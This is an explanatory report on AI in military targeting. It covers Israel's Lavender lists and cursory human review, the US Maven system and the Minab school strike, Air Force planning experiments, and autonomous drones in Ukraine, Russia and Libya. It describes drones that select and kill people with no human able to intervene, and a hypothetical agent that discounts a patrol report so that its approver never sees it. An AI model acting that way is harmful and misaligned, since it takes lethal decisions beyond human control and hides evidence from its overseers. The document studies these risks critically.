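Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. B. called this the peak and said the number changed constantly with the threshold and with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The army did not necessarily attack everyone the software marked. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets of every kind, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), so it cannot have carried out a separate strike on each marked person by then.

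The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own checks on suspected junior militants. Each check consisted of confirming that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. The Turkish state broadcaster's article *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (TRT Haber, 2026), which is hostile to the Israeli army and calls it genocidal in the title, broadens the claim by presenting 20 seconds as the army's average.

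The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The officers said the army then let them adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The table shows how long it would take to review the whole list if all three figures are correct and one officer's 20 seconds applied to everybody. It also shows the time needed for two slower reviews. All the times are based on each reviewer working 12 hours a day.

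| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Ten reviewers would need | Reviewers needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Under 2 days | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 26 days | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 154 days | About 110 |

The slowest review, at half an hour per name, would have taken a lot of staff time, but the army had enough people to do it. Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the directorate Israel created in 2019 to produce targets had hundreds of officers and soldiers. About 110 of them could have reviewed every name for half an hour within two weeks, although they would have had to drop other work, and half an hour may be too short to establish that somebody is a fighter. B. said he checked dozens of targets a day. If he checked 60 for 20 seconds each, the checks took 20 minutes in total, while a 12-hour shift would have allowed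 12 minutes for each. He no doubt had other duties, but the number of names alone does not explain why the checks were so short.

An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000. Sampling error makes this number uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true number could plausibly lie between 2,400 and 5,000. Other doubts about the figure are more serious. B. said that officers attacked people with lower ratings when targets ran short, and those people were presumably more likely to be civilians. The sample was also checked for links to Hamas, which is a looser standard than being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that nobody outside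 the army has audited the result.

B.'s check would have caught few of these mistakes. It could remove a woman from the list, but not a wrongly marked man or the brother with the borrowed phone. The Patriot crew's checks in 2003 had the same weakness. Listening to the same voice for half an hour would not have improved B.'s results.

### What makes an approval a real check

A reviewer can correct a recommendation only if she sees the evidence behind it. A rating of 87 indicates the software's confidence but doesn't include that evidence. If the score depends on a phone and two chat groups, for example, she needs to know that, and whether anything independent of the phone connects its current user to Hamas. The officers said the army did not require them to look at the raw intelligence.

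How long a person needs to approve a target depends on the evidence. A photograph of a rocket launcher in a field may take a minute. A claim that a man belongs to a secret organisation takes longer, because someone has to find out who he is and who has been using his phone. According to the officers, before the war an officer who wanted to target a person at home had to cross-check evidence of his rank, find his address and establish when he was there.

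The analyst approving a target also needs the authority to refuse. Officers said that when Lavender classified a man as a militant, they were in effect told to treat this as an order. A junior analyst who cannot see the evidence and must persuade a superior in order to reject a name will seldom try.

Even a reviewer who has all of these can fail under pressure to meet a quota. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" B. said. An officer who worked in the army's AI-based targets directorate said its staff measured their work by the number of targets they generated. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This pressure may have started at the top. According to TRT Haber's summary of a later +972 report, the chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that the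 air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. That account is third-hand and comes through a partisan outlet.

An army could publish how often its reviewers reject names to show that its reviews are real. If one name in ten is wrong, reviewers who catch the mistakes should reject about one in ten. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the list was far more accurate than the sample suggested or that reviewers were missing the errors. The IDF's statement does not include this rate, and an investigator could not determine it from the site of a strike.

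Reviewers can also learn from errors, but only if somebody looks for them after the strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while the army was using it. TRT Haber reports a further claim by +972 that whenever the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the army's records would not have shown when the software had marked the wrong person.

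### Formality or independent review

According to the officers' accounts, human approval had become a formality for junior suspects. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". Automation bias may have played a part, since he said the checks became shorter once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. But the officers also said the army had told them they did not need to question Lavender's results, which was a decision by commanders.

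The IDF says that analysts verify every target independently and that the systems only organise intelligence. According to its public explanation of June 2024, which *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises, the Gospel directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, the analysts investigate them, and an authorised officer must then approve each target.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The officers' testimony has weaknesses, since they are anonymous, the journalists chose them, and they disagree about timing. Officer E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs, whereas others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after two weeks and widened the tracking lists after that. But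 several officers described their own part in killing civilians, which people rarely invent, and some defended the system. The IDF holds records that could show who is right, but it has responded by describing its rules.

Defenders make arguments that the official statement leaves out. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In September 2026 the researcher Amy Neustein argued in Israel National News that Israel needed to process intelligence quickly because Hamas held hostages and Western governments were pressing Israel to shorten the war. According to a summary in Lebanon24's *Who Chooses the Targets in Gaza?* (2026), she also wrote that checking everything by hand might have pushed the army towards less precise methods, and that human analysts have biases too.

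The comparison with human analysts is fair, but nobody has published the figures needed to make it. The old procedure's error rate may have been higher or lower than 10 per cent. But the procedure produced only a few dozen names, so even with a high error rate it could not have put thousands of the wrong people on a list. Neustein's point about time explains why reviews might have been short, but it is not evidence that short reviews were enough.

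### The software and the casualty limits

Commanders, not Lavender, decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks commanders allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and several times allowed more than 100 for a senior militant commander. The limits were lower in the American campaign against the Islamic State, according to Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run it. He said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, and that the usual limit for a strike on a low-level militant commander was zero. The IDF denies that it set such limits by category of target and says that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive.

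Suppose the army bombs 100 marked men at home, ten of them wrongly marked, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, made up of 500 bystanders and the ten wrongly marked men. If the software made no mistakes, the army would carry out 90 strikes and kill 450 civilians. If the army kept the faulty software but waited until each man was alone, it would kill ten. The officers' limits set the maximum number of bystander deaths per strike, not the average, but with any similar numbers, the decision to bomb men at home with their families kills far more civilians than the identification errors do.

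The software enabled the army to carry out more strikes. Commanders had decided that the army could kill any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank. Analysts working by hand could not have found tens of thousands of such people quickly. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks or less. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day, and did not run out. The policy required many names and the software supplied them, so neither alone explains the total. Programs also estimated how many people were in each house, but +972 Magazine reports that the estimates were inaccurate, so a commander could exceed his own limit without knowing it.

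Some of the destruction had little to do with Lavender's ratings. Nearly half of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence officers said that these strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said that every one had a legitimate military target. On 17 October 2023 the army bombed a refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander whom it hardly needed Lavender to identify. One source said that the army had authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians and had only an imprecise location for Nofal.

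B. said that commanders cut the limit from 15 civilians to five after the first week. Attacks then became "really difficult", he said, because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home, and commanders later raised the limit again.

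## How much speed AI adds to US targeting

The US military also uses software to prepare strikes, and the US Air Force has compared how fast some experimental tools and people work. Those comparisons help show whether requiring a person to approve each attack would waste the speed that AI provides.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American program is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

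When the software detects a possible target, such as a rocket launcher, it draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst checks the label. To strike the launcher, a user selects the box, and Maven ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). After approval, the order goes to the firing unit, and analysts later record the damage in the same system. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

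Much of the time AI saves is in collecting information rather than analysing it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is right, software that gathered everything instantly would make the work about 33 times faster without shortening the analysis. His figures are rough, and he has an interest in the program's success.

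The analyst's check of the label matters because Maven has made more mistakes than human analysts. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, while analysts identified 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

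### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised everything from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and then with live rounds. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched an exercise in June 2023. She reports that about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war.

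That hundredfold reduction is in staff and does not mean that targeting became a hundred times faster. CSET withheld operational details because the military still uses the system, so outsiders cannot tell how the corps measured performance. Some steps did become very quick. By 2024 the corps could pass on a target digitally in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET, a defence news site.

The study is also the source of the much-quoted figure of 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. That figure is a goal set by Army leaders, not a result. At that rate, a single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while 20 people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds. An army could therefore reach the goal with serious human approval only if many people made the decisions.

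### Iran, 2026

The United States used Maven on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not identify the AI systems.

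These numbers are weak evidence of how much speed the software added. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a possible war. Many of the first day's targets were probably already on such lists. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach. CSIS does not explain how it arrived at "ten times".

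### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's experiments offer a more direct comparison. In 2025 it held three two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, in the summer, was about choosing a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI, built tools to help them, and then compared crews with and without the tools.

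In Air Force targeting tests, AI software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave those figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, but said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of mistake was recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would have blinded the sensor. He expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

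The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the tools' accuracy as "on par" with people's. It also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, an officer would have about 90 bad options for each problem, and no crew could read them all.

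At the third event, in September, American, British and Canadian personnel had the harder task of producing whole plans, such as for an airstrike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. The Air Force's own report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), gives the results.

| | Second event: choosing a weapon | Third event: whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Time, people | 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes |
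| Time, software | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under 1 minute |
| Workable, people | No figure published | 48% |
| Workable, software | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool |

The 97 per cent figure is for one of several tools, and its makers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that the software could process it. The human score is low partly because the Air Force wanted to challenge the participants. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that they had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, using unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of background. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing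 options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The simulation for the third event did not fully include weather, which had exposed the software's weakness in the second. Staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

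Checking the software's options uses up part of the time saved. Suppose an officer in the second event spent one minute on each of the ten options. The task would then take about ten minutes instead of 16, assuming the crew working without AI checked its own three options as it went. The speedup would fall from 120 times for producing options to 1.6 times for the whole task. The officer could save more time by stopping at the first good option.

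A follow-up experiment in May 2026, which combined three kinds of tool into one process, gives a better idea of the overall gain. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team completed five or six taskings in the 50 to 60 minutes that one used to take (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment*, 2026). This is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data, but a fivefold gain for people using the tools is more plausible than a hundredfold one.

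### What approval costs

The share of an attack's time spent on approval depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an attack on a rocket launcher takes 100 minutes: 60 for analysis, two for approval and 38 for the rest, mainly flying to the target. Suppose AI then cuts the analysis to five minutes.

| Minutes | Without AI | With AI | With AI and no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 60 | 5 | 5 |
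| Approval | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 43 |

AI saves 55 minutes, and removing the approval saves another two, or 4 per cent of the remaining 45. The commander would gain far more by keeping an aircraft closer to the target. But the approval takes up a larger share of the time as the other steps get shorter. If an armed drone were already overhead and the steps that take 38 minutes took three, the attack would take ten minutes and the approval would account for a fifth of it. A ship has 17 seconds to respond to a fast missile, and a ten-second approval would use more than half of that. When jamming blocks the radio link, as it often does in Ukraine, the approval may never arrive.

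Approvals can also form a queue. An officer who spends two minutes on each target can approve 30 an hour, so the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would take at least 34 officers. The first day in Iran was much less demanding, with 1,000 targets spread over the whole day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 33 hours of work, which two officers on duty at a time could have done. At half an hour each, it would have required 21 on duty. In a planned air campaign, many people can review targets at once, so careful approval requires extra staff more than extra time. Central Command had less reason to hurry its reviewers than a ship's captain has.

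### Does the faster side win?

The military case for speed often draws on John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change, so the opponent acts on outdated information and falls further behind with each round. Wood and colleagues place decision-support software in the first three steps, where it gathers information, builds a picture of the situation and ranks options. Klare reports that US officials valued Maven in Iran because it let them pick new targets quickly enough to stop Iranian forces from recovering.

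Speed helps only if it shortens the step that was holding up the attack. If the launcher in the example drives off after an hour, the 100-minute attack misses it and the 45-minute attack hits it, even with the approval included. If it drives off after half an hour, both attacks miss, even without the approval. Removing the approval from the 45-minute attack matters only if the launcher leaves between the 43rd and 45th minutes.

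The war offers some support for the argument. After ten days, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. But these declines could be due as much to the number of American bombs, or to Iran saving its remaining missiles, as to faster decisions.

Targeting decisions also have to be right. On the first day, US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led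 to the Minab school strike* (2026).

That account comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report, in which anonymous officials described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, they said Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

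Albergotti's sources had blamed people, not AI, in March, and officials told the New York Times much the same. That is compatible with speed also contributing, because people left a wrong entry in the database and a faster process gave others less opportunity to notice it. The error could have been found, since satellite images had long shown a separating wall and a playground. The published reporting does not show that software decided to attack a school.

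The school could not move, so spending another half-hour checking it would have brought almost no military disadvantage. Planners had a reason to strike many targets at once, since launchers and commanders disperse after the first bombs fall, but that justifies striking mobile targets first, not rushing the review of buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

Faster analysis could have made time for that review. A Canadian officer who took part in the third DASH event hoped that AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". Commanders can use the 55 minutes saved in the example to examine the target more closely or to attack another one. The officials' account suggests that in Iran, commanders mostly used the time to attack more targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes this choice as trading deliberation for speed. *AI military targeting may move faster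 than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the problem at a hearing in Washington in September.

### Escalation between two fast sides

If both sides speed up, each may gain little, and their leaders may lose the chance to stop a clash from growing. Suppose a radar operator mistakes a patrol for an attack and his force fires. Leaders on the two sides need an hour to meet and telephone each other. In that hour they will face one response if each takes 45 minutes, but twelve if each takes five, with deaths on both sides that make it harder to back down.

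The argument is plausible but poorly tested. The Air Force's experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how quickly one side could make plans, how many it made and how good they were. The published results do not cover how an enemy with similar tools would respond, so they support the claim that AI speeds up planning but do not settle how great the danger of escalation is.

A reported near-miss at sea is suggestive evidence at most. In October 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about the US military's preparations to intercept a misidentified ship, which they called a misuse of AI that "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The account comes from the president's political opponents, and FedScoop's report does not explain what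 the AI did. An interception at sea also takes long enough to discover a mistake, whereas an exchange of missiles may not.

Even when a human approves each strike, an officer may correctly confirm that a radar belongs to the enemy without knowing that destroying it will start a wider war. Governments can require senior leaders to approve strikes on certain targets, such as another state's early-warning radars. This deliberately slows the response, so a force that prizes speed will be tempted to delegate the decision.

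### When AI agents gather the evidence

Even without time pressure, an approver's decision depends on what they see. Until recently, software such as Maven mostly labelled images and ranked options while people decided what else to look for. An AI agent takes over more of that work. It is a program in which a language model receives a goal, plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results, and continues until it rates the goal as met.

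In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that such agents can leave approval in place while moving the judgement elsewhere. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, identifies four features that make agents useful to armies. They seek data on their own initiative, interpret unstructured and conflicting reports, break a goal into smaller ones, and remember earlier steps. In one of her examples, a commander asks which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent notices that three cameras have picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes, and estimates which truck the hostage is in.

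The same abilities can mislead an officer looking for rocket launchers. Suppose an agent spots a long vehicle and sends a second drone, whose heat sensor finds a warm engine. A patrol report mentions a cattle market nearby, but the agent gives it little weight because it is old. The officer sees a picture, a location and the words "launcher, 92 per cent". She has ten minutes and full authority to refuse, but sees no reason to. The important judgement was the agent's decision to discount the patrol report, and she doesn't know that the report exists.

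Davidovic concludes that using agents to combine battlefield data or manage a battle is incompatible with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the standard under discussion at the UN. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic, and she does not object to every military use of agents.

An AI agent that combines conflicting reports into one coherent account can hide disagreement that should make a commander hesitate. Commanders have always relied on staff to filter information, but they can question an analyst and may hear about it when two analysts disagree. Engineers could partly reduce this problem with AI agents by making them list the evidence they discounted and link to the original reports. The officer would then need time to read those reports, so approval would take longer than two minutes.

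Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have used agents this way. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and CSIS lists a tool for interactive assistants among Maven's functions. Klare reports that Maven, combined with a language model from Anthropic, could draw up ranked target lists, review the damage after a strike and produce new lists within minutes. None of this shows that an agent decided which evidence an American commander saw before a strike.

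Agents could also look for reasons not to attack. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. Automatically searching for a playground or a school's website takes little effort, and it would give the approver evidence to act on. But some Central Command staff trusted Maven to catch outdated intelligence even before Palantir built these functions. Once Maven usually does catch it, they will have more reason to stop checking for themselves.

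## Ukraine: drones that attack after losing contact

A drone pilot in Ukraine cannot count on an order reaching the aircraft, as an officer who approves a strike in Maven usually can. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have come to depend on small, cheap attack drones that pilots steer by radio, and both jam the other's radio links. By the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets that Ukraine destroyed, according to Ukrainian officials cited in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security site. Because jamming can stop an approval from arriving, engineers on both sides have developed software that can finish an attack without the pilot and, in a few reported cases, find the target as well.

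### How jamming breaks the link

The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and sends back steering commands. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, an officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the pilot's signal to an Eminem song, which he can drown out with a more powerful speaker or make unintelligible by playing another rapper at the same speed. His unit also uses spoofing, in which it poses as the drone's operator and sends false commands.

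The radio link between pilot and drone tends to fail close to the target. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, and defenders usually put jammers near whatever they want to protect. Suppose the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power. When the drone is halfway between them, the two signals are equally strong. After nine-tenths of the journey, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's. Real equipment is more complicated, but between jamming and hills or buildings that can block the signal, pilots often lose control in the last seconds, when they most need it.

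Depending on their programming, some drones then fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit takes advantage of this by switching its jammer on and off, which can keep a drone going back and forth until it runs out of fuel.

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone to its target over the last stretch, so the drone doesn't need a link to its pilot at that point. For example, the pilot flies the drone towards a truck and selects the truck on her screen, and the software follows it in the camera image until impact. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, dates Russia's use of machine vision in its Lancet-3 attack drone to the middle or end of 2023. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of another type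 that resists jamming. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article for a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that pilots still steer the drones by hand until they are near the target. According to a caption in the article, full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the commands. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but if it holds, the pilot stays in control until impact. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told The Kyiv Independent that any advantage in the contest over jamming is temporary.

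### Finishing an attack and finding a target

Suppose a pilot selects a truck carrying a rocket launcher and loses the link 20 seconds before impact. The software steers the drone into the truck. She cannot call it back, but a human was in the loop because she chose that truck. Now suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any military truck it finds on a stretch of road, and the drone has no link when it arrives. The software selects the truck and nobody can stop the attack, so the human is out of the loop. The HARM and Harpy missiles differ in the same way.

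Nobody can cancel either attack at the end, but one drone flies without control for 20 seconds and the other for ten minutes. In 20 seconds, a pedestrian covers about 30 metres, and the pilot has only just seen the surroundings. In ten minutes, a pedestrian can walk more than 800 metres and a bus can travel eight kilometres, so the commander may know almost nothing about who is on the road when the drone attacks.

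Terminal guidance can also select a new target by accident. If the truck drives behind some trees and the software picks up a similar truck on the other side, the drone hits a vehicle the pilot did not choose. Whether a person selects every target therefore depends partly on what the drone does when it loses sight of one.

The word "autonomous" often hides these differences. In *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, quotes an adviser who says that jamming over Kyiv stops Shaheds (long-range Russian attack drones) that rely on GPS or radio, but not autonomous ones. A drone that navigates without GPS may still be flying to a building that a person chose.

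*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian government prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian officers discuss openly. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones received a "Terminator" mode*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone battalion said that current drones can lock on to a target and follow it over the last metres, while a person gives the final command. The prohibition makes more sense if it forbids software to choose whom to attack. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) supports this reading, describing a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people.

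### The test near Bakhmut

In a mid-2024 test, Ukrainian forces reportedly let drones choose whom to attack. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy to New Scientist, which published his account on 10 June 2026. Ars Technica also reported it.

According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Ars Technica article, ten quadcopters took about ten minutes to fly three to five kilometres to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which the software searched a set area and attacked any enemy targets it found. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Tom's Hardware reports that people later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers,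 one truck".

If the account is accurate, software selected and killed at least two people while nobody could intervene. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this, "if true", the most concrete confirmation yet of such a killing. The evidence is thin because nobody recorded the attack, and the drones that flew over afterwards could show bodies and a wrecked truck but not what had caused the damage. Artillery or a piloted drone might have caused it, since the front was active. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

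Kokhanovskyy had an interest in making Ukrainian drones sound formidable, but he had little reason to invent something that his government officially forbids. RBC-Ukraine adds that the company he now heads had no part in the test and that its product leaves the final command to a person, so the story does little to promote that product.

He told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." But by his own account, ten drones hit about three targets, or fewer if the soldiers were in the truck. Because the drones had no link, the people who launched them could not know whether each of the others missed, found nothing, attacked the same truck or hit something that the later flight did not find.

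An academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that drones are more effective militarily with a human in the loop. Ukraine apparently did not repeat the test, which fits that view. But RBC-Ukraine gives other reasons for not using the mode widely: the law, the danger to Ukrainian troops and civilians, and the elaborate planning each mission needs. Other officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so at least some of them thought the method was worth pursuing.

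### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front, but hit a neighbouring building and exploded, killing three people. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that nobody was steering it. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), they believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would look for an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank.

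The wrecked drones that investigators examined had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have steered them or called them back. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, points out that this does not prove that the drones chose their targets, because a drone without an antenna could follow a programmed route. The drones also carried a camera and a small commercial computer, but a drone can use those for navigation alone. Investigators found terrain images on the computer that would have helped the drone stay on course.

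The code is stronger evidence. The computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its contents showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the drone could select a target as well as navigate to one. But the code would not show what the software did on 6 July. The drone may have recognised a propane tank and tried to reach it, mistaken something else for one, or flown into the wall before it recognised anything.

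It is also unclear how much of this evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had not exploded, and the article did not show the fatal one. Officials said the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but several drones attacked the city, and one that explodes usually leaves less to examine. The computer's manufacturer confirmed that the device the reporters photographed was its product, but that does not verify what the Ukrainians read on it. The investigators belong to one side in the war, though they also reported that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, which supports their account. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The New York Times that if the findings are correct, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind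 killing civilians.

Many headlines call the Zaporizhzhia drone "fully autonomous", which is only partly right. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if the target was a particular tank, the software selected it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but they also picked the place, which gave them far more influence over who might die than the Ukrainian unit had if it only set an area to search. The Zaporizhzhia drone falls somewhere between ordinary terminal guidance and the drones near Bakhmut.

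The deaths may have resulted from a navigation error rather than the software's choice of target. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. A pilot could have crashed into the same building, but nobody had the chance to see the people sheltering there and turn the drone away, as a pilot with working video might have done.

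Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from these systems by August. In September, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Russian group's attempt to develop a fully autonomous drone swarm with the help of its model Claude, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026).

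### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Claims about the first killing by an autonomous drone go back at least to 2021. In March of that year, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that drones had hunted down General Khalifa Haftar's troops and convoys in 2020 as they retreated from the forces of the Turkish-backed government. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter, as one of the weapons, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon able to attack without a data link to its operator. Many news outlets then reported that a drone had probably killed people without human orders.

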